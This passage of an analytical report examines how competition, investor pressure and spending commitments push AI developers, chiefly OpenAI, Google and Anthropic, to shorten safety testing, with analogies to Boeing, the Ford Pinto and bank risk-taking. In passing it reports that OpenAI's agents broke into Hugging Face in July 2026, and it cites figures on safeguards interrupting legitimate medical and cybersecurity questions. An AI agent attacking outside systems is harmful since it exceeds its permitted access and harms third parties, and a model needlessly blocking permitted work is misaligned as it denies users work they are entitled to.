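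In Qi's model, firms that hurry have to sell a visibly worse product. A real developer can finish an AI system, skip some of the tests for dangerous abilities and sell something that looks the same to customers. It loses less by hurrying, so Qi may understate the temptation.

Qi also finds that a mandatory waiting period can backfire. If a firm can't improve its system while it waits, it finishes development earlier to keep the same release date, and the public gets a worse system. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem, as does a waiting period during which the firm may keep fixing faults.

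A company can also release a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can either release a new model to everyone or give it first to people defending computer systems, leaving attackers with the previous version. Whether a public release does more harm than good depends on how much the new model improves on the last one, not on its absolute capability. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, early access for defenders was the best choice across the range of costs the study examined. A leader with a large improvement can therefore have a good reason to delay general release, but it gives up some sales.

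### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind chatbots, but the company had held its own chatbots back. It announced a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and judged it too risky to release, according to an April 2023 New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The report draws on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft.

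After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's agenda in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). He wanted a set of AI products ready at once. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who reviewed sensitive products. In a recording that the newspaper reviewed, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that Walker had said to the executives, "This is the company priority." The recording is better evidence than most for this period because Gennai was speaking to colleagues soon after the meeting.

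The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the Times, reported that Google called the effort a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. Microsoft moved at the same time. Its search engine, Bing, was a distant second to Google (Mollman, 2023, in Fortune), and its investment in OpenAI gave it access to the company's technology. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product in a new field "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks.

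Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press noticed it.

Google then asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal. In March two reviewers in Gennai's group recommended that Google block the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She said that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had added risks to the document.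 Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had limited the release because of these debates.

People on Google's Bard team told The Information, a technology news site, that legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. These figures cover all the work on a feature, so they don't show how much safety testing Google cut. Microsoft employees said the company applied its AI guidelines inconsistently, and in March it laid off the remaining members of an ethics team. Microsoft replied that hundreds of people still worked on ethics.

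Google led the search market by a wide margin but was behind in chatbots, which threatened that lead. It rushed to catch up, and became less cautious only after a rival had overtaken it. Microsoft was behind in search and hoped that a new technology would change that.

### OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a clearer case of a leader hurrying. OpenAI had by far the most popular chatbot, though Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index earlier that year. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's conference. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) that executives wanted to launch before the conference to take attention from Google.

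Three people told The Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the team that ran the tests partly confirmed this account, telling the Post that the tests took a single week, which was "squeezed" but enough to complete them, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests took nine days. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

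These accounts agree that the time was short, and one comes from someone defending the process. It is harder to say how much time OpenAI cut, because the testing procedure was new and had no normal length. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, but that included both testing the model and training it to behave better.

The Journal's sources also said that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its published safety assessment, rated the model's risk as medium, the highest level at which the company's rules allowed a release. If that rating is right, the hurried tests gave the correct result, but outsiders could not see the evidence until the card came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

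OpenAI held back part of the product, a new voice feature. It demonstrated the feature at the May event but waited until late July to give it to a small group of users, saying it needed more time for safety and reliability work. A company can win attention with an announcement and keep testing before release, as long as customers will wait.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. It spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, some of whom said testers had less than a week to check o3. METR had about three weeks with an early version. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched o1 on Epoch AI's index in late March, so OpenAI no longer had a clear lead among released models, although it had shown o3's results in December.

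According to the report, former staff also said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, a problem that a count of days doesn't capture. The company replied that the versions were essentially the same. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI updated its safety framework on 15 April, the day before it released o3. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

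The clause covers safeguards, such as filters and limits on access, and doesn't mention testing time. It also applies only after a rival releases a dangerous system, which will seldom happen while OpenAI has the most capable models. So the clause matters most when OpenAI is behind or level, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI would hurry when it is ahead. It may still affect how rivals behave, since developers have less reason to expect restraint from each other if one's weak safeguards allow another to weaken its own. Ten months later, Anthropic made some of its own commitments depend on competitors.

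### From OpenAI's code red to the autumn of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it went to the top of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Altman told colleagues that Google had passed OpenAI in some areas, according to Big Technology, a technology newsletter. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) reported that he declared a code red on 1 December and called for an intense push to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, noted that Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

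OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot but no longer the best released model. One source told Fortune (2025) that a Google lead in performance could destroy OpenAI's business of selling model access to other companies, and that a free Gemini could destroy its subscription business too.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, too soon for the code red to have changed much besides the launch date and the last weeks of work. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing. Qi writes that managers overruled employees who wanted delays, but gives no source. The effect on other products is better documented. OpenAI put off work on advertising and shopping features to concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI led in users and was responding to the loss of its technical lead, but there is little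 evidence about what happened to the tests.

By the autumn of 2026, AI developers were releasing models much more often. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week in early September, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). NDTV reported that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had counted 16 models from ten Chinese companies that month. NDTV put the total from the main American developers at 10 to 12 or more.

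Releases again came close together in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th. OpenAI, which had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) took these dates from the companies' own pages. Fable 5.2 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

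The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models released by four American companies between January and 18 November, or about one a week. OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. Many were smaller or cheaper versions of other models, and such versions may need less testing.

Release dates don't show how long a company tested a model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI may have started testing it before the earlier model was out. The companies also restricted access to their riskiest products. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that passed its checks, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. They could release quickly to most customers and still be careful about who got the most dangerous abilities.

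### Whether being first keeps users

ChatGPT, the first popular chatbot, is the best evidence for Schillace's view that the first company wins. In a survey of 237 users more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 67% used it, 48% used Gemini and 25% used Claude.

But respondents used an average of two of the survey's seven products, so most of ChatGPT's rivals were gaining users without having to take them from ChatGPT. Of the 14 people who had made Claude their main tool, 11 had come from ChatGPT. These numbers are small, and the most popular product usually loses the most switchers, but they show that an early lead doesn't keep every user.

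Interviews in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) help explain why people stay with one product for some tasks and not others. One participant kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it had information about his interests and he thought teaching Claude the same things could take a whole day. Another habitually used ChatGPT to come up with ideas and Claude to polish the writing.

Software developers are similarly mixed in their loyalty to models. *State of AI* (2026) analysed use of OpenRouter, a service that makes switching easy by giving developers access to many companies' models through one connection. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active with it five months later. Later groups were much less likely to stay. The study attributes this to early users having found the first model that could do their job and then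 built their systems around it. Being first therefore helps most when a model makes a new kind of work possible. A model that is only slightly better than its predecessors keeps fewer users, however early it comes out.

Latecomers have also done well. Google said in May 2026 that the number of regular Gemini users had more than doubled in a year to 900 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google could put Gemini in products that people already used, so this growth reflects its reach more than the quality of its chatbot. Anthropic's Claude came out months after ChatGPT and never became as popular, but Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion in November 2026, against about $70 billion for OpenAI.

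Microsoft's experience doesn't fit Schillace's email. Bing had a chatbot before Google's search engine did, but it ended 2023 with about 3.4% of the world search market, less than one percentage point more than before it added the chatbot, according to the web analytics company StatCounter.

Easy switching has two opposite effects on when developers launch. It makes a head start less valuable, because customers will leave when something better appears. In Qi's model, that would mean later releases. But easy switching also means that a developer loses more customers when it falls behind, because they don't wait for it to catch up. The closely spaced releases of 2026 fit the second effect better. They suggest that developers release often to avoid losing customers each time a rival moves ahead, and would do so even if being first brought no lasting advantage.

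### Aircraft, cars and software

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of competition putting pressure on the development of a dangerous product. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering a new aircraft, but after American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011, Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. The board approved the plan in August.

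A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes strong pressure at Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, keep to the schedule and control costs. Managers cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics and 8,000 hours from flight simulator work. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

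The committee had internal documents and testimony, which researchers seldom have for AI companies. But Boeing was responding to a rival. Airlines started flying the A320neo in January 2016, more than a year before Boeing delivered the first 737 MAX, so Boeing's haste resembles Google's after ChatGPT more than a leader's choice about how to use a lead. Some of the damage also came from Boeing's wish to save airlines the cost of retraining pilots, which encouraged it to play down the new software. More time for testing wouldn't have removed this competition over price.

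People often cite the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car, as another case of haste. Ford wanted to compete with Volkswagen and Japanese manufacturers, and Mark Dowie wrote in the magazine article *Pinto Madness* (1977) that Ford developed the car in about 25 months instead of the usual 43. To save time, Ford made the factory tools while engineers were still designing and testing the car, so later changes would have been expensive. Crash tests showed that the fuel tank could leak after a rear-end collision, but Ford went ahead with production. Dowie also accused the company of calculating that paying for deaths would cost less than fixing the tank.

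Later scholarship undermines the most famous part of this story. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that Ford's calculation concerned fuel leaks when cars rolled over. Ford had prepared it for a federal regulator, using the regulator's own value for a life. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about normal for a small car, though the car did worse in fires after rear collisions. *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) found no moment at which anyone at Ford knowingly traded lives for money. Engineers had followed the normal practice of the time, and no federal standard for rear collisions was yet in force.

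Schwartz's main corrections concern the calculation and the number of deaths, so they mostly don't affect Dowie's account of the short schedule. It is much less clear that the schedule caused the fires, because engineers who considered the design normal might have kept it even with another 18 months. The same uncertainty applies to AI testing, because a company can cut its testing time without releasing anything it would have stopped after a longer test. Like Boeing, Ford was trying to catch up with competitors, in its case in the market for small cars.

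Companies can change software after selling it, as they can with AI. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the choice between fixing bugs before release and fixing them afterwards. Writing a fix costs about the same however many people use the program, so the cost per user falls as the market grows. This gives the seller a reason to release a program early with more bugs and repair it later. Schillace made a similar argument in his email, calling it a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later".

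But Arora and colleagues also found that a seller without competitors releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Early release gives people the benefits sooner, and the seller can send everyone a fix at little cost. By this reasoning, some early AI releases may be good for the public. For example, when the new Bing's chatbot became hostile in long conversations, Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days.

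The argument for releasing a model early and fixing it later depends on the fix arriving before much harm has happened. A developer can correct a rude chatbot for all its users overnight, but it can't take back instructions that a model has already given to someone planning an attack. It also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

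## Investors, revenue and spending commitments

Losing sales to a delay is harder on a company that has already committed to spending. Investors value AI developers mainly on expected revenue growth. A developer that expects growth has to order computing capacity a year or more before the customers arrive, so it signs long contracts, many of which require a minimum payment even if the capacity goes unused. Most of its computing bill is then fixed, while its revenue still depends on how much customers use its models.

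Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it ordered enough capacity for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and its forecast was off by a year.

Executives at such a company can see what a month's delay costs, because revenue falls short of the plan. The benefit is harder to see, because an accident prevented by longer testing doesn't appear in the accounts, and nobody can be sure it would have happened.

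The company has to pay its computing bill whether or not it delays, so a delay costs only the revenue the company would have earned in the meantime. The bill adds pressure if lower revenue could leave the company unable to pay, or force it to raise money on worse terms.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 provides the best evidence of how this works at a frontier developer. Before such a sale, an American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

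The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a company in which ordinary shareholders have little power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Even Amazon, which has invested $13 billion since 2023, has no votes and no board seat, according to Mint's *Explained*.

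Outside investors therefore can't vote out executives who delay a release. But nothing in this structure requires executives to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, so people a model might harm can't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Anthropic announced that the trust's newest member is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

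Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't restrict themselves similarly, as quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Investors therefore have reason to dislike delays, because the company's income depends on replacing its products quickly. Two customers also provide about a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so losing either to a better model would hurt.

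Anthropic also warns investors that testing too little could lead to significant expense, because it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages show what Anthropic's lawyers considered possible but are weak evidence of how executives choose release dates.

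Mowshowitz finds the rest of the filing less reassuring. He says that Anthropic won't slow down alone, that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. An investor could take that as a warning about safety or as a reason to buy.

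### A bill of $3.1 billion a month

Anthropic's computing contracts, including leases, total about $900.9 billion, and some run until 2045. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes the amounts for four large suppliers from the final prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports the terms in the last column, which come from a confidential September draft that Reuters saw.

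| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms in the September draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Fixed unless Microsoft breaches the contract |

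Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month. At that level, SpaceXAI alone would take 55 cents of every dollar of revenue. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, which reduces SpaceXAI's share to 46 cents. If a delay instead cut third-quarter revenue by a tenth, the share would rise to 61 cents.

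Anthropic may have more freedom to cut this spending than these figures suggest. The SpaceXAI deal was worth up to $84.5 billion in the September draft. Anthropic has since enlarged it, and the notice period may have changed. If Anthropic can still cancel most of the deal with 90 days' notice, it is firmly committed to only about $9.3 billion at a time. The Google and Amazon contracts are much harder to get out of, so Anthropic would still be paying these two competitors if it paused.

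Small changes in revenue can have large effects on Anthropic's profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, sales partners and marketing. If that share was the same in the third quarter, 5% less revenue would have roughly doubled the loss, to about $1.1 billion.

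Developers can still use their chips during a delay, though. Tom's Hardware found that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also told investors that customers consistently want more computing capacity than it has. If it delays a pretraining run, it can use those chips to serve paying customers, or rent less capacity at short notice.

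If Anthropic holds back a finished model for more tests, it has already spent the training budget and earns nothing from the model. Fixed bills therefore make it harder financially for a developer to delay a release than to delay its next training run. Postponing a run could even improve a developer's accounts in the short term, though it would leave the developer with a weaker product to sell later.

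### Cash, valuation or commitments

Anthropic had $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* notes that, apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more. The business also brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from accounting rules that require a company to record a loss when its rising value makes its convertible notes more expensive.

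Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The money it had in June would cover payments at that rate for 22 months with no revenue, not counting staff pay. In November it sold new shares worth about $105 billion before fees.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If it would otherwise keep rising by that amount each month, a three-month delay that stopped all growth would cost about $0.8 billion in the first month, $1.7 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third. The total of $5 billion is less than 4% of the money Anthropic had in June, so it could easily afford the delay. The real cost would probably be lower, because existing models would still attract some new customers.

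The later bills are a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, well above October's run rate. Understanding AI concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. The total of about $900 billion also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements with no fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic could handle one three-month delay, but it would struggle if growth slowed for years.

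Anthropic keeps adding to these commitments. Bercea reports that the company signed or amended agreements worth about $105.7 billion after 30 September, less than three weeks after Amodei had called for slower development. These agreements don't contradict his call, because Anthropic could use the capacity for safety research or for customers, but they do increase the revenue it needs.

Slower growth affects Anthropic's valuation much sooner than its bank balance. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. After a briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Revenue had grown by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 145% in the second. The drop was at least a hundred times the $5 billion in the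 example, because buyers were estimating many years of future profits from a few months of sales.

Mowshowitz blames the slower growth partly on customers disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, the episode shows how investors react when a developer's products fall behind. They might react differently to a developer that holds back a good model for a few weeks.

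A lower valuation makes raising money more expensive. To raise its $105 billion, Anthropic issued new shares amounting to about 10% of the company. At half the price, it would have needed to issue about 18%. The founders would still have controlled 50.1% of the votes, but existing shareholders, including staff, would have owned less of the company, and their shares would have been worth less.

Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus that it had postponed its pretraining run, but it still sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Buyers were weighing many other facts, so this doesn't show that they approved of the delay, but it didn't ruin the sale.

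If investors push developers to hurry, the pressure should be greatest just before a developer sells shares. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was further from its share sale, warned customers that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work. This contrast fits the explanation, but more accurate filters could also account for Anthropic's fewer interruptions. OpenAI also had a recent reason for caution, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

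Given these figures, a need for cash is an unlikely reason for Anthropic to hurry now. Its commitments and valuation both depend on several years of rapid growth, so they press it to develop successive models quickly. They do not explain well why it would cut a few weeks of tests.

### OpenAI's financing

OpenAI's investors have attached conditions to their money. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, still controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns that it had once presented as a safeguard.

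In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $35 billion depended on further conditions. Press reports said these included OpenAI listing its shares or reaching AGI. If so, Amazon was offering OpenAI money directly for building AGI, which is much closer to paying for speed than anything in SoftBank's terms. OpenAI has not published either agreement in full, and no known condition requires it to release a model by a certain date.

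OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. By the autumn it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment, and was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's share sale. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that growth had accelerated after the launch of Astra. Raising money on the success of its latest model gives a company a reason to have another one ready for the next funding round.

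OpenAI's spending plans have been even larger relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times its annualized revenue of about $20 billion. A year later, Anthropic's commitments were about 11 times its annualized revenue, though they cover a longer period. Altman argued that having too little computing power was a bigger risk for OpenAI than having too much. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that much of the original plan was flexible.

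The timing of OpenAI's haste counts against financing as the main explanation. Altman told staff in November 2022 to prepare ChatGPT quickly, before Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment of January 2023 and long before the largest computing contracts. The Financial Times reported shorter tests in 2025, when OpenAI's financial needs were growing, which fits the financing explanation better. But OpenAI also had stronger rivals by then, so the comparison can't separate the effects of financing and competition.

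OpenAI was already seeking money when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Yeni Safak reports that Altman had called going public this year "ill-advised" and that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027. OpenAI therefore had no listed share price that could fall on the news, but investors negotiating a valuation would still have noticed the cancellation.

### Google and Meta

A developer that pays for AI with profits from other businesses should be freer to wait. Google's parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations in 2025 and spent about $91 billion on equipment and buildings. Meta generated about $116 billion and spent about $72 billion. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so executives there don't have to fear a shareholder revolt. Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025.

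Google's advertising profits gave it the freedom to move slowly, and before ChatGPT it used some of that freedom to keep its chatbots in the laboratory. After ChatGPT, it hurried because it thought chatbots threatened its advertising business, even though it had more than $100 billion in cash and securities. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. In 2026 it released major models almost as often as Anthropic.

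Pichai told Google's investors in July 2024 that spending too little on AI was a greater danger than spending too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. The following month Meta raised its spending forecasts, and its shares fell by about 11% in a day. In that case investors wanted Meta to spend less on AI, but Zuckerberg kept spending.

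Meta released fewer models in 2026 than Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, but it was also behind them, so the difference may reflect its competitive position more than its finances. Having other businesses also doesn't remove all need for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and Yeni Safak reports that Meta is also looking for funds.

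Google and Meta are racing even though they don't need investors' money to survive. Financing may still matter somewhat, since it determines how many developers can race and how much computing capacity they can buy. It explains the scale of the race better than it explains any one company's choice to skip tests.

### Injuries, buyouts and banks

Researchers can use workplace injuries to study how financial pressure affects safety, because governments count injuries and companies publish their accounts. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records for individual American workplaces with the finances of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected drops in its cash flow, and they fell after it received extra cash. Some of the evidence comes from events that changed companies' cash for reasons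 unrelated to safety, such as a temporary tax break on foreign profits. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because badly run companies had both more debt and more accidents.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Cutting back on safety therefore hurt shareholders as well as workers, yet companies short of money still did it. A developer struggling to pay for computing capacity might likewise cut back on testing, especially if most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

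The study's result shouldn't apply to Anthropic while it has more cash than almost any other company, but it could apply later. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC on the first day of trading that he hoped to use debt at some point. Long equipment leases already work much like debt, since the payments continue when sales fall. Smaller developers that depend on their next funding round are closer to the companies in the study.

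Listed companies also face quarterly forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies whose profits just met or barely beat stock analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had injury rates about 12% higher, or roughly one injury for every 24 workers compared with one for every 27. Managers seem to have reached their targets partly by giving staff more work and cutting spending they could postpone, such as maintenance and training.

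The effect was stronger where unions were weaker and where insurance premiums depended less on a company's injury claims. Both conditions reduce what a company pays for its accidents. AI developers would pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, so the same pattern should appear in their tests for catastrophic risks when they are close to missing a target. Analysts will probably find Anthropic's quarterly revenue hard to forecast while it grows by almost half in three months, so a few weeks of sales will seldom decide whether the company meets a target. As growth becomes steadier, a single late model release could matter more.

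The study doesn't prove that forecasts caused the injuries, because being unexpectedly busy could both help a company meet its target and lead to more injuries. The injuries also happened to a company's own staff and usually showed up within the year, while a dangerous ability that testers miss might never cause visible harm.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) suggests that investors don't always make companies less safe. The researchers used government survey data to follow the same workplaces before and after investment firms bought listed American companies. Injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% and stayed lower, even though these buyouts are usually financed with a lot of borrowed money and debt was associated with more injuries in the earlier study. The researchers found no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private.

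One possible explanation is that the bought-out companies no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter, which would fit Caskey and Ozel's result. The new owners also had most of the votes and planned to sell the company a few years later, so they had a reason to fix problems that would lower its price. Anthropic has gone from private to listed, and the buyout evidence suggests this would put somewhat more pressure on it, though its founders' control of the votes may protect it from some of that. OpenAI is still private, but it may face short-term pressure anyway because it prepares figures for funding rounds so often.

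The history of banking suggests that a high valuation could make a developer more careful. For decades, American regulators limited competition among banks, and a banking licence was valuable because it promised steady profits, which a bank would lose if it failed. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that growing competition reduced the value of these licences, and that banks then took more risks because they had less to lose. Deposit insurance made this worse, since insured customers had little reason to withdraw their money from a risky bank.

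Keeley tested the idea on large American bank holding companies by comparing the market value of their assets with the value on their books. A higher ratio suggested that a bank had more market power. Banks with higher ratios kept more capital to absorb losses and paid lower interest on large deposits that insurance didn't fully cover, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

By the same logic, a company worth more than a trillion dollars should try hard to avoid accidents that would probably destroy its value. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by October OpenAI was seeking a valuation almost 50% higher than in March. Investors apparently didn't think the attack had done lasting damage, so they gave OpenAI little financial reason to fear another one of that size. A developer would have more to lose if a government could revoke its permission to operate.

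A protected bank could keep its profits by doing much the same thing every year, while an AI developer is worth a trillion dollars only if it keeps growing. Falling behind could destroy most of that value, as a catastrophe could, and is much more common because leads last about 12 weeks. Keeley's result should apply best to a developer with a secure lead, whose customers would stay even if its next model came out late.

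## Pay, careers and beliefs of staff

Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes, but they can't build a model alone. Frontier developers depend on researchers and engineers who often own shares, want recognition for important work and could quickly find a job at a rival. If these people prefer speed, a cautious executive will face resistance from staff as well as from outside the company.

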